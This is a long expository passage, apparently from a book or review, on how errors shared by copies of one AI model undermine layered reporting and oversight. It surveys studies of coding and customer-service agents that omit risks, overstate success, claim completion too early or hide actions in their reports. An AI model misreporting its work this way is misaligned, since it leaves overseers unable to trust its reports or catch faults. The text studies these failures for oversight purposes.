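Many problems last through more than one report. The chemical company's valve will stick for six weeks, and the plant sends a report every week. If each of the four levels decides independently, and anew each week, whether to pass on the warning, it has a 24 percent chance of reaching the top in any one week and an 81 percent chance of getting there at least once in six weeks. The average wait is about four weeks.

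If every level has the same fixed blind spots, the warning arrives in the first week or never, so the chance that it has arrived stays at 70 percent however many weeks pass. In the independent chain, each weekly report gives the warning another chance to get through, as each added branch does in the table, and the total chance passes 70 percent with the fifth report. That is too late if the tank bursts in the second week, so the identical chain can still be safer for an urgent fault.

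People often don't decide afresh each week what to report, so a plant manager who left out the valve one Monday will probably leave it out the next. But managers go on leave and change jobs, and the same kind of fault may appear at another plant whose manager takes it seriously. If the model drafting the reports has a blind spot for that kind of fault, it would leave it out at all twelve plants, and would continue to do so after a change of manager.

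Variation between runs of the model makes this less severe. In the mixed example, a hard type has a 6 percent chance of reaching the board in any one week but a 32 percent chance of reaching it at least once in six weeks, and it will eventually get through. Only a type that the model drops every time never reaches the board. For recurring problems, the difference between omitting a warning nine times in ten and omitting it every time therefore matters more than the small gap in rates suggests.

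### What silence and agreement are worth

Boards also draw conclusions from reports that mention no problem. Suppose 20 of 100 tanks have an urgent fault, and a branch with a single level reports 14 of the faults and raises no false alarms. Of the 86 tanks it doesn't mention, 6 are faulty, or 7 percent. A second branch that omits faults at the same rate, but independently of the first, would report about four of those six. Only about 2 percent of the tanks that neither branch mentions would then be faulty.

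If the second branch has the same omissions as the first, it finds none of the six, and the risk for an unmentioned tank remains 7 percent. A board that wrongly assumes the two branches are independent will think the risk is less than a third of its true size.

For ratings, a single number can express how much information several reporters provide. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two reporters, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Reports can agree even when their errors are unrelated. For example, two accurate reports about a sticking valve will agree because the valve sticks.

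Suppose the board averages the ratings of n reporters. Each one's error is zero on average, and its average square is v. To find the average square of the combined error:

1. Add the n errors together and square the sum. This gives n terms in which an error multiplies itself, each worth v on average, and n(n − 1) terms in which the errors of two different reporters multiply each other, each worth rv on average.
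2. The total is nv + n(n − 1)rv. Since the board divides the sum of the ratings by n, divide the square by n². The result is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.
3. For m independent reporters, r is zero and the same calculation gives v/m. Setting the two results equal gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

This m is the effective number of reporters. Ten reporters with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5 it can never exceed two. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand reporters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula because people in the same neighborhood tend to give similar answers.

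*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that when the errors in several estimates are positively correlated, the value of each additional estimate to a decision-maker can fall very quickly, and the total value has a limit. An estimate from another branch may then not be worth collecting, even if it is as accurate as the others.

The effective number doesn't reflect a constant error that all reporters share, because it depends on r, which measures only whether errors rise and fall together from one case to the next. If every reporter subtracts exactly 2.5 points from every fault, r doesn't change. Even if a thousand reporters' other errors were unrelated, their average would still be 2.5 points too low.

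### How reporters come to be correlated

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even voters in a secret ballot usually make correlated errors because they share evidence, concepts and methods. If one voter is wrong, something misleading is more likely to have affected the others too.

In *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026), each reporter follows a common source with probability π and otherwise judges independently, and the source is exactly as accurate as the reporters. The correlation between two reporters' verdicts is then π², the probability that both follow the source. If each copy of the AI falls back on a shared habit half the time, the correlation is 0.25, and all the copies together are worth at most four independent reporters. If each does so a third of the time, the correlation is about 0.11 and the limit is nine. A correlation that looks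 small can therefore mean that the copies rely on a shared habit quite often.

Omissions in different branches become more correlated as the chains get longer. In the mixed example, each level keeps easy types 90 percent of the time and hard ones 50 percent, which is 20 points either side of the average of 70. The correlation between the omissions of two levels is the square of that distance divided by the average times one minus the average, or 0.2² / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.19. After four levels, the survival rates are 66 and 6 percent, about 60 points apart instead of 40, and the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.38 between two whole branches. Ten such branches are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A test that compares single drafts from two copies would therefore underestimate how similar two long branches are.

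Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate, and found a similar figure, with the nine models worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. These were different models, so copies of one model may well do worse.

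Shared evidence also correlates errors, as it did with Curveball. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors' votes usually depend on what happened only through the evidence they all see. So even two careful people who share only the test log would make somewhat correlated errors about the valve.

### Condorcet's theorem and correlated votes

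The belief that agreement among many people is good evidence has a mathematical basis. In 1785 the French philosopher Condorcet showed that a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority vote if the question has a right answer, the jurors are equally accurate, each is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent. The jury's reliability approaches certainty as it grows. If each of three jurors is right 70 percent of the time, all three are right 34 percent of the time and exactly two are right 44 percent of the time, so the majority is right 78 percent of the time. With eleven jurors, the majority is right 92 percent of the time. If the jurors always vote alike, a jury of any size is right only 70 percent of the time.

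Krishna Ladha extended the theorem to correlated votes in 1992. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, give his result as a formula for the lowest chance that the majority is right. It needs only the average accuracy of the voters and the correlations between pairs of them. When every voter has the same accuracy p and every pair the same correlation, the formula simplifies to

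(p − ½)² / [(p − ½)² + p(1 − p)/m],

where m is the effective number of voters. Adding voters thus improves Ladha's guarantee only as far as it raises the effective number. If 101 independent reporters are each right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right at least 98 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.1, the guarantee falls to 84 percent, and it can never exceed 85 percent however many reporters join.

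As Arrhenius and Markström note, the real figure can be much higher than the guaranteed minimum. Ladha's result also implies that negative correlation is useful. If reporters tend to make opposite mistakes, then when one is wrong, another is more likely to be right. This is a mathematical argument for Downs's overlapping offices with opposed interests. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) recounts later work in which Ladha modeled votes that share a common component, such as an information source or a way of processing evidence. He found that a majority can still beat an individual under broad conditions, but by less as the correlation rises. So if reporters shared a model, their agreement would be weaker evidence, but not necessarily worthless.

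Condorcet's assumptions also imply frequent disagreement. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90 percent of the time, at least two will be on each side in about 61 percent of cases, although the majority is almost certain to be right. If advisers agree more often than independent advisers would, after adjusting for easy questions and unequal accuracy, their errors are probably correlated. A board whose reports never conflict therefore has a reason to check them, even if it doesn't know what they leave out.

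### Why one correlation figure is not enough

Two groups of reporters can have the same average accuracy and the same correlation but very different chances of being right collectively. Braha and de Aguiar attribute the general point to the economist Serguei Kaniovski, and Aksu's analysis of shared causes makes it easy to see. Suppose each reporter in one group is right 80 percent of the time on four-fifths of problem types and 30 percent of the time on the rest. Each reporter in the other group is right about 94 percent of the time on two-fifths of types and about 54 percent of the time on the rest. Both groups average 70 percent, with a correlation of 0.19.

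As the groups grow, their majorities settle on the more common answer for each type of problem. The first group's majority ends up right about roughly four-fifths of the types and wrong about the rest, where adding reporters only makes the wrong answer more certain. The second group's majority ends up right about every type, though correlation slows it down, because its reporters are right slightly more than half the time even on the hard types. For an organization that uses the same model throughout, the important question is therefore whether the model is usually wrong on some kinds of problem, which an average correlation will not reveal.

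The effect also depends on which reporters' errors are correlated. Suppose an organization has ten departments of ten people. Errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a department, because colleagues share a boss and habits, and no correlation between departments. Each department is then equivalent to about 1.8 independent reporters, and the whole organization to about 18. If the correlation were 0.5 between every pair of the hundred people, they would be equivalent to just under 2. An eleventh department would add the equivalent of about 1.8 independent reporters in the first case and almost none in the second.

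Marcus Pivato has proved a general result of this kind, which Braha and de Aguiar also review. Large groups can still find the truth if the average covariance between members (roughly, how strongly their errors move together) becomes small as the group grows. This can happen when people are influenced mainly by their neighbors. The habits of human departments may often be local in this way, but a model that everyone uses adds some correlation between every pair of departments, as fear of Mao also did in 1958.

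## How similar are the errors of copies of one model?

The value of several branches depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Researchers have begun to measure this correlation, mostly with test questions whose answers they know. In these tests, two copies of a model doing the same job give hardly more information than one. Giving the copies different roles helps on some tasks but barely helps on others.

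### Copies with the same job

A model's weights and context fix the probability of each next word, and chance decides which word is chosen. Two copies with the same context therefore draw from the same probabilities. If the model leaves the sticking valve out of 95 percent of its reports, one copy will mention it and the other will omit it in only about one case in ten.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes individual agents as "low variance" and gives examples. When 30 agents came online at the same time to build a game, 18 gave their working version of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray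 tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

These are selected anecdotes, and most of them concern choices rather than errors. But the agents could have picked almost any name, title or project, and a copy drafting a report is similarly free to choose what to mention first.

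Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how similar the answers were in teams of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The teams answered 724 difficult multiple-choice questions, 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, and 1,017 math word problems whose answers could be any number. Every copy first answered alone, then saw the other answers and could revise its own in two further rounds. They calculated each team's effective size from how varied its answers were, so a team whose copies all gave the same answer counted as one, and a team split evenly between two answers counted as two.

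After the debate, teams of 30 had an effective size of about 1.2 on both sets of multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on the word problems. Agreement was measured on a scale where 1 means that every copy gives the same answer. On the 724 difficult questions, it was already about 0.97 before the copies saw each other's work, so the debate could raise it very little. On the word problems, it rose from 0.51 to 0.78.

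This measure also counts agreement on right answers, so 0.97 does not mean that the copies shared 97 percent of their errors. The word problems reveal more about shared errors, because a single copy got only about one in ten of them right. When copies rechecked their own work without debating, a team of 30 produced quite varied numbers and had an effective size of about six. But when Bertalanič and Fortuna looked only at whether each copy was right, extra copies soon stopped adding information, because the copies tended to fail on the same problems. Similarly, two drafts of a site report might differ in every sentence and both leave out the valve.

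Copies of a larger version of the same model varied even less. The group's effective size stayed below about 1.05 on the multiple-choice questions and 1.3 on the word problems, however many copies joined the debate.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, ran a bigger study with a task closer to a reporting decision. They had 28 models approve or reject 1,557 items: claims to compare with evidence, worked solutions in mathematics, short programs, and answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. Each model judged every item four times, three of them with some randomness in the output.

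Li and Hai estimated a latent correlation. They assumed that each vote depends on a hidden score, with approval when the score falls on one side of a cutoff, and estimated how strongly two hidden scores must be correlated to produce the observed votes. For repeated runs of one model, the median was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. These numbers are higher than the correlation between the votes themselves, which is at most about 0.63 when the latent correlation is 0.84. Even so, a majority vote among three runs of one model did hardly better than a single run.

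The models in that comparison gave one-word answers. In a smaller check on 200 claims, Li and Hai let five models reason step by step before answering. The latent correlation between runs of the same model on false claims fell from 1.00 to 0.80, although they could estimate the new figure for only four of the five. A model that reasons first may therefore catch some errors on a second run that it missed on the first, which matters when the same valve comes up in every weekly report.

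### Copies with different jobs

At the chemical company, the copies that write for the plant, the inspector and the board have different instructions and documents. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different contexts and will not all run on Claude. It still expects many agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

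*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) measured how much assigning different roles to copies of a model changes the correlation between their errors. Three copies played a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, and judged whether evidence supported claims. Across six datasets, the correlation between the advocate's and the domain expert's errors ranged from 0.67 to 0.93. The correlation between the skeptic's and the advocate's errors varied more, from 0.29 to 0.98. By the formula for the effective number of reporters, two reporters with a correlation of 0.93 are equivalent to 1.04 independent ones, and two with a correlation of 0.29 are equivalent to 1.55.

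The role of looking for faults made the most difference, but only on some material. If this carries over, the inspector's copy could add something when instructed to search for what management has missed, but very little when told only that it works for the safety office. The three characters also spoke in turn, so part of the correlation may come from later speakers following earlier ones, which copies in separate branches cannot do.

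### How different are different models?

Models from different companies share many errors, and two copies of one model probably share at least as many. An organization could have another company's model write the second report, but both reports could still contain some of the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. For each pair, it took the multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer. On the Helm leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if errors were random. On a second leaderboard, with up to ten options per question, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with an expected 13 percent.

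Pairs from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models that had neither in common. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, yet when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8 percent of the time. A buyer who chooses two brands may therefore get two models that make nearly the same errors.

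Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity between models in a way that adjusts for accuracy. Suppose two models are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82 percent of the questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they instead agree on 91 percent, which is halfway from 82 to 100, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

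Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from other models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71 percent of the answers from a small model in its own family, but only 67 percent from a more accurate Llama model. A copy that checks another copy's report is more similar to the author than these judges were to the models they marked, so it will probably accept many of the errors it would have made itself.

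Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Most of the models tested are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such tests, but if the trend has continued, they share a larger proportion of those mistakes.

Kohli's study allows a comparison between models' correlated errors and people's. Nine models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, each of which 100 people had also labeled, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Ten people from the same pool were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset. That implies an average correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, so people's errors were also correlated, but at most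 about half as strongly as the models'.

The comparison somewhat favors people, because their own majority defined the right answer. When the models as a group read a sentence differently from the crowd, the study counts that as a shared error, even if the models' reading was better. Whether two models came from the same company again made little difference. The correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

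A forecasting study found a much higher figure, but it is less informative than it looks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events with known outcomes. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74 to 0.82, which Spiro contrasts with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

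But every model's error is measured against the same outcome, so errors can be correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two forecasters ignore the questions and pick random numbers, mostly between 30 and 70 percent, and half the events happen. Both will be too low on every event that happens and too high on nearly every other one, and their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86. Spiro's figures are therefore weak evidence of a shared blind spot, and the human range is comparable only if it was calculated the same way. A better sign of shared bias is that all three models overestimated how often things would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which averaging their forecasts would not correct.

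Spiro also found that the models' biases across five subject areas resembled those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT existed, though five areas are too few to prove much. If the resemblance is real, models may have learned some of their biases from people, possibly including the habit of softening bad news.

### Errors when things are bad

All these figures average over cases in which something is wrong and cases in which nothing is, but errors can be more strongly correlated in one kind of case than in the other. Li and Hai separated the two. A judge can err by rejecting a true claim or a working program, which is a false alarm, or by approving a false claim or a broken program.

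In Li and Hai's data, the average latent correlation between open models from different families was about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Some pairs erred together more on the bad items, especially on factual claims and popular misconceptions. The data don't show that this happens generally, but it is worth checking for in a particular set of models.

When reviewers' decisions are more correlated on defective reports than on sound ones, unanimous approval can be a sign of a defect. Suppose nine reviewers each approve 75 percent of sound reports and 25 percent of defective ones, as in one of Li and Hai's illustrations. Suppose also, as an extreme case, that they decide independently on sound reports but always agree on defective ones. All nine then approve a sound report only 7.5 percent of the time (0.75⁹), but a defective one 25 percent of the time. If one report in ten is defective,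 a single approval lowers the chance of a defect to about 4 percent, but nine approvals raise it to 27 percent. A vote of eight to one would prove the report sound, because these reviewers never disagree on a defective one.

Real reviewers will be less extreme than this, but the example shows how a board could misjudge its copies by watching them in ordinary weeks. If a copy at one plant occasionally raises a false alarm while the others do not, the copies seem independent, but they might still all fail to report the same real fault. To find out, the board would have to test them on reports it knows to be defective.

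For copies of one model, the latent correlation is often so close to 1 that it can differ little between good and bad cases. The board then has roughly one independent vote in either case, and it learns about as much from unanimity as it would from that one vote.

### Do hard questions explain the overlap?

Some errors overlap because the questions are hard, as happened among the 27 missile programs. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) base an objection to much of the research above on this point in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They argue that agreement is excessive only relative to a baseline, and that the choice of baseline can determine the result.

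In the earlier example with easy and hard types of problem, the levels' omissions had a correlation of 0.19 even though the levels decided independently of one another within each type. All of that correlation came from the mix of easy and hard types, but a baseline that uses only accuracy, like Goel and colleagues', would count it as similarity.

Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the two leaderboards from Kim and colleagues with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They estimated a difficulty for every answer option, to account for wrong answers that tempt everyone. On Helm, most of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative. On the other leaderboard, part of it remained. The models there clustered by developer rather than by the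 subjects they were good at, so Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture is real.

But the adjustment can also hide the correlation it is meant to measure, because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own failures. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the questions that all of these models got wrong counted as very hard, and no excess correlation remained. When they added models from other companies, some of which got those questions right, the correlation among OpenAI's models appeared. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so the data alone cannot determine which baseline to use.

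Two runs of one model on the same notes differ only by chance, so they would be independent to someone who knew exactly how likely the model is to leave out the valve. Measured against that baseline, copies have no excess correlation. But the board does not know that probability, and it learns very little from a second run. The plain correlation, whatever its cause, is the right figure for judging how much evidence agreement provides.

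An organization deciding who should write the second report needs to know the baseline, because changing the author achieves little if people and other models would also have overlooked the valve. Kohli measured an item's difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed about it, so that failures peculiar to models would not be counted as difficulty. In the main dataset, difficulty explained only 7 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. With a finer scale, it explained at most about a third of the gap in any of the three datasets. Even on items where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Models seem to share errors that most people avoid, at least on this kind of task.

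### From test answers to reports

Copies of a model have more room to differ when writing a site report than when answering a multiple-choice question, because a report requires choosing among dozens of facts and many possible phrasings. However, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) suggests that models' responses vary little even with this freedom. It collected 50 responses from each of 25 models and found that their metaphors about time fell into two groups, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

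*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this. Its reanalysis did not find two groups, and it criticizes the original study for comparing the responses with answers to unrelated requests. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a form even if their ideas differ, and between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs passed the original study's threshold for convergence. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some real similarity may remain, but the reply does not settle whether it does. It also found that changes to the prompt reliably make responses more varied. Evidence on free text is therefore weaker than evidence from tests, and Jo and colleagues consider the right baseline for it an unsolved problem.

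The board's main worry is whether the same facts are missing from both reports, not whether the wording is similar. Each fact is either included or left out, a yes-or-no outcome like the votes in Li and Hai's study. But a judge in that study looks at one item at a time, whereas the plant's copy of the model weighs the valve against everything else that happened that week. It can leave the valve out without getting any fact wrong. If asked directly, the same copy might well answer that a sticking relief valve is dangerous.

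The closest thing to a test of such priorities is a third dataset from Kim and colleagues, in which 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Measured against human ratings, the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. The researchers made the human ratings themselves, so any quirk in their judgment adds the same error to every model's ratings and raises the correlation, as the outcomes did in Spiro's forecasts. The result is still some evidence that different models treat the same things as important, and copies of one model presumably do so more.

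In all of these tests, every judge sees the same material. This situation is closer to that of the plant's copy and the inspector's copy, which both start from the same test log, than to that of successive levels of a chain, which each read a different text. High correlations are therefore more plausible between branches, where they do the most harm. In the earlier example, a correlation of only 0.19 between levels removed most of the ten branches' advantage, and even the lowest correlation between the skeptic and the advocate was higher.

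None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give copies and people the same week of plant notes, in different roles, and compare which facts each leaves out.

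## What do models leave out of their own reports?

Errors that copies of a model share do the most harm if they also lean one way, for instance toward good news. The best evidence on which way they lean comes from coding agents, which write and test software and then report to the person who gave them the job. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) points out that the software around such an agent logs every command the agent runs, and that the agent doesn't write this log. Researchers can therefore compare the agent's report with a record of what happened.

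These comparisons show that agents leave out much of what they could tell a reader who asked. Their false claims mostly overstate success, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for omissions, and some recent models err toward caution.

### What a reader can recover

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an agent's work appears in its reports. The study used 37 tasks from a standard collection of real bugs in open-source Python programs, where hidden tests check whether a fix works. The agents all ran on one model, HY4-preview, and received four instructions in turn: investigate the bug, fix it, run the tests and report, and assess the remaining risks.

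After each step, HY4-preview listed individual facts about the work, such as a failed attempt, a decision or a risk, from the full record, including the commands, their output and the agent's reasoning. It then turned a sample of these facts into questions with reference answers. One fresh copy of the model tried to answer the questions from the agent's reports up to that point, and another tried with the full record. The model also graded the answers, giving half credit for partly correct ones.

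Across 4,799 questions, readers of the reports scored 52.0 percent and readers of the full record scored 92.7 percent. Xu and colleagues also asked the agents the same questions, in a duplicate of each session so that the questions could not affect the work, and the agents scored 93.6 percent. The agents therefore still had access to nearly everything missing from their reports. If the same holds for the chemical company, the plant's copy could probably answer correctly if the manager asked whether anyone may run the tank, but a manager who has read only about "an intermittent valve issue" has little reason to ask.

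Some of this gap is unavoidable, since the reports averaged 4 percent of the length of the full record. But the reports also left out important facts. Two models separately judged which of 200 sampled questions would matter to a supervisor. On the 125 scored questions that both considered relevant, readers of the reports scored 55 percent and readers of the full record scored 91 percent. Readers of the reports did worse on the questions judged irrelevant, scoring 37 or 38 percent depending on the judge. Length was not the only constraint, because readers scored roughly 8 points higher when a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same total length.

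The gap also remained when the fix succeeded. In the 30 tasks where the hidden tests confirmed the repair, readers of the reports scored 57 percent at the final step, compared with 92 percent for readers of the record.

The exact size of the gap depends on the tasks and questions. The gap was 41 points on the 37 tasks, which were not chosen at random and included too many easy bugs, and 46 points on 39 further tasks. Questions written by a model may also focus too heavily on file names and other details that a supervisor wouldn't need, but the gap was still 37 points on 74 questions that two models judged not to depend on such details.

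Xu and colleagues did not test human programmers' reports, so a person might leave out just as much. They also analyzed only one run of each task, so their results don't show whether a second copy of the model would have left out the same facts. Both comparisons matter for an organization that uses the same model throughout.

### Facts left out and facts left vague

In one task, the agent changed how Django, a widely used framework for building websites, checks that a visitor is still logged in. While analyzing its fix, it found that the change could cause a server error on sites with certain custom user accounts. Someone who changed their password on one device and then opened the site on another would see the error instead of being logged out. The agent didn't convey this in any of its reports, even though the user had by then asked it to assess the remaining risks. A reader of the reports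 failed to explain the problem in three attempts, while a reader of the full record succeeded in all three.

In another Django task, the agent wrote two test scripts. One was a fake database program that printed the settings it received, and the other tested the connection with and without a password. The report mentioned a test with a fake database program but did not name the scripts or explain what each one did, so a reader could not tell what had been tested.

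Two people reviewed 195 of the facts that readers had failed to recover from the reports. They estimated that 55 and 59 percent of the lost information came from facts the reports mentioned in too little detail, and 42 and 34 percent from facts the reports left out. The margins of error are too wide to establish that vague mentions account for more than half of the lost information.

The plant's report has the same defect as the one on the test scripts. It mentions the valve, so it would pass a check for whether the valve appears, but it omits the instruction not to run the tank. Xu and colleagues found that adding another brief mention of 99 of the vaguely reported facts made no detectable difference to readers' scores. Adding evidence from the record raised scores by 19 points more than the mention did. The researchers knew the right answer when they chose that evidence, so the gain is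 larger than an ordinary report writer could achieve. It was still 14 points after they excluded the passages closest to the answer.

These omissions may favor good news. A model that classified the lost information judged that the reports had failed to convey 89 percent of what readers missed about failures, compared with 55 percent of what they missed about progress. Readers missed the rest for other reasons, such as misreading the report. But these figures don't establish how often information about failures is lost in the first place. Some of the omitted failures were also harmless. In one task, a test run crashed because of a shell setting, and the agent repeated it successfully and reported only the final result, as most supervisors would want.

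### False claims of success

A report can be badly incomplete without containing a false sentence, as the chemical company's three documents are. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied claims that were false or went further than the agent's records supported. They took cases from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between programmers and coding agents, choosing those where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 235 (69.3 percent) overstated what the work had achieved. The rest misreported a number, an action or a test result, credited work to the wrong place or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation.

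Most of the examples involve real work. One agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it successfully with a stand-in for the program the plugin had to work with. It then told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the real program hung on the next attempt. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version.

The 69.3 percent figure may overstate the lean toward optimism, because a claim entered the sample only if a user noticed it. A user who is told that a fix works will find out if it fails, but has little reason to complain if a fix reported as doubtful turns out to work. The figure may also understate the lean, because some claims in the other categories were too optimistic as well. For example, one agent reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to little more than a line showing that the check had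 run.

Yang and colleagues estimated how common such claims are by examining one report from each session in a separate random sample. Of 435 reports, 162 (37 percent) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 100 of those contained more than one. This estimate doesn't depend on users' complaints, but it isn't broken down by the direction of the error. It also covers only programmers who agreed to publish their sessions, which excludes private company code.

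The challenged claims came from an earlier collection, described in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). Tang, Chen and colleagues used a model to search 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes where a user objected to something the agent had done. In 23 percent of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. Between February 2025 and April 2026, objections became rarer relative to the number of user messages, but the share that involved inaccurate reporting grew. Agents may therefore have improved faster at the work than at describing it, although the mix of tools and users also changed.

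Reddit users make similar complaints. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described a failure in how an agent had handled a task. These posts described 6,623 separate failures, of which 17.3 percent were misrepresentations, including 10.3 percent where the agent misreported its own actions. The misrepresentations did not always flatter the agent. One user's agent said it could not send email, although it was connected to Gmail.

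These percentages describe what people post about. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, the users were no more likely to have encountered the failures that were common on Reddit than the less common ones. They also expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice. None of the 23 categories in their taxonomy covers a report that is accurate but leaves something out. Users can notice a false claim when they try the software, but they discover an omission only if its consequences affect them or they read the log, so complaints probably understate how often omissions occur.

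Automatic checks can also miss omissions. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the log, and it caught 87 percent of the false or unsupported claims in their sample. But it checks only the claims a report contains, so it could pass every sentence of the plant's report without flagging the missing instruction.

### Do models from different developers lean the same way?

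A DeepSeek model's reports were about as incomplete as HY4-preview's. When Xu and colleagues ran 12 tasks with the DeepSeek model as the agent, the gap between the reports and the record was 53 points, compared with 52 for HY4-preview on the same tasks.

The evidence on false claims is more mixed. SWE-chat can't settle whether models differ, because Claude models wrote 95 percent of the responses for which the model is known. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared eight models from five developers on simulated customer-service tasks, where a database shows whether, say, a refund went through. In 36 percent of 1,730 failed attempts, the agent told the customer that it had succeeded. In 44 percent it admitted failure, and the other cases were unclear. Every model made some false claims of success, but the rate ranged from 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79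 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. An organization's choice of model could therefore greatly affect how many false reports of success it receives.

Because Advani looked only at failed attempts, the only clear error a report could make about the outcome was to claim success. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, used a design that could detect both overstated and understated progress. They required agents on telephone-support tasks to end each message to the customer with one of four labels: more information needed, ready to act, partly done, or completed. They compared these labels with the true state of the task.

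Of the eleven models that ran the full set of tasks, four usually left out the label for the task's current stage. Among the models that did report, five were least accurate in the middle of a task. In 82 to 90 percent of their errors there, they named a stage that the task had already passed, and in the rest they claimed completion too early. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 were much more accurate mid-task, but they labeled finished tasks correctly only 48 to 64 percent of the time, and every wrong label they gave at that point named an earlier stage. Models from three developers thus shared a tendency to understate their progress.

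Understating progress can be risky too. "Ready to act" meant nothing had changed yet, so an agent that used this label after changing a customer's settings hid an action somebody might have wanted to stop.

These results conflict with Advani's less than they seem to. Both studies used the same benchmark, and Advani found the fewest false claims of success in the benchmark's telephone-support tasks. Models falsely claimed success in 3 percent of failures there, compared with nearly half in the airline and retail tasks. The simulated customer in the telephone tasks can check whether the repair has worked, which may discourage false claims, although Advani had only one such set of tasks and it also differs from the others in other ways. A one-word label is also a much simpler report than a written account, because the model doesn't have to choose what to mention.

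Wang and colleagues also found that models often claimed completion too early when another system had to finish the task. In scripted scheduling and customer-support tasks, they took away the tool that the model needed for the last step and assigned that step to another system. Nine models then labeled the unfinished task as completed 64 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent when they had the tool and the responsibility themselves. Because the experiment made both changes together, it can't separate their effects. Organizations routinely divide work this way. If the purchasing department is responsible for the replacement valve, the plant's copy of the model might report the maintenance as complete while the old valve is still on the tank.

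## What happens when the same model reads and rewrites the report?

In those studies, agents reported on work they had just done. The regional copy at the chemical company instead reads and rewrites reports from the plants' copies, and it can make those reports worse by dropping a fact or leaving out the conditions on a claim.

Recent experiments suggest that models at this level rarely repeat an obvious mistake they can check, but often drop the conditions attached to a claim. It is much less clear whether they do worse when a copy of the same model wrote the report.

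### Models in senior roles

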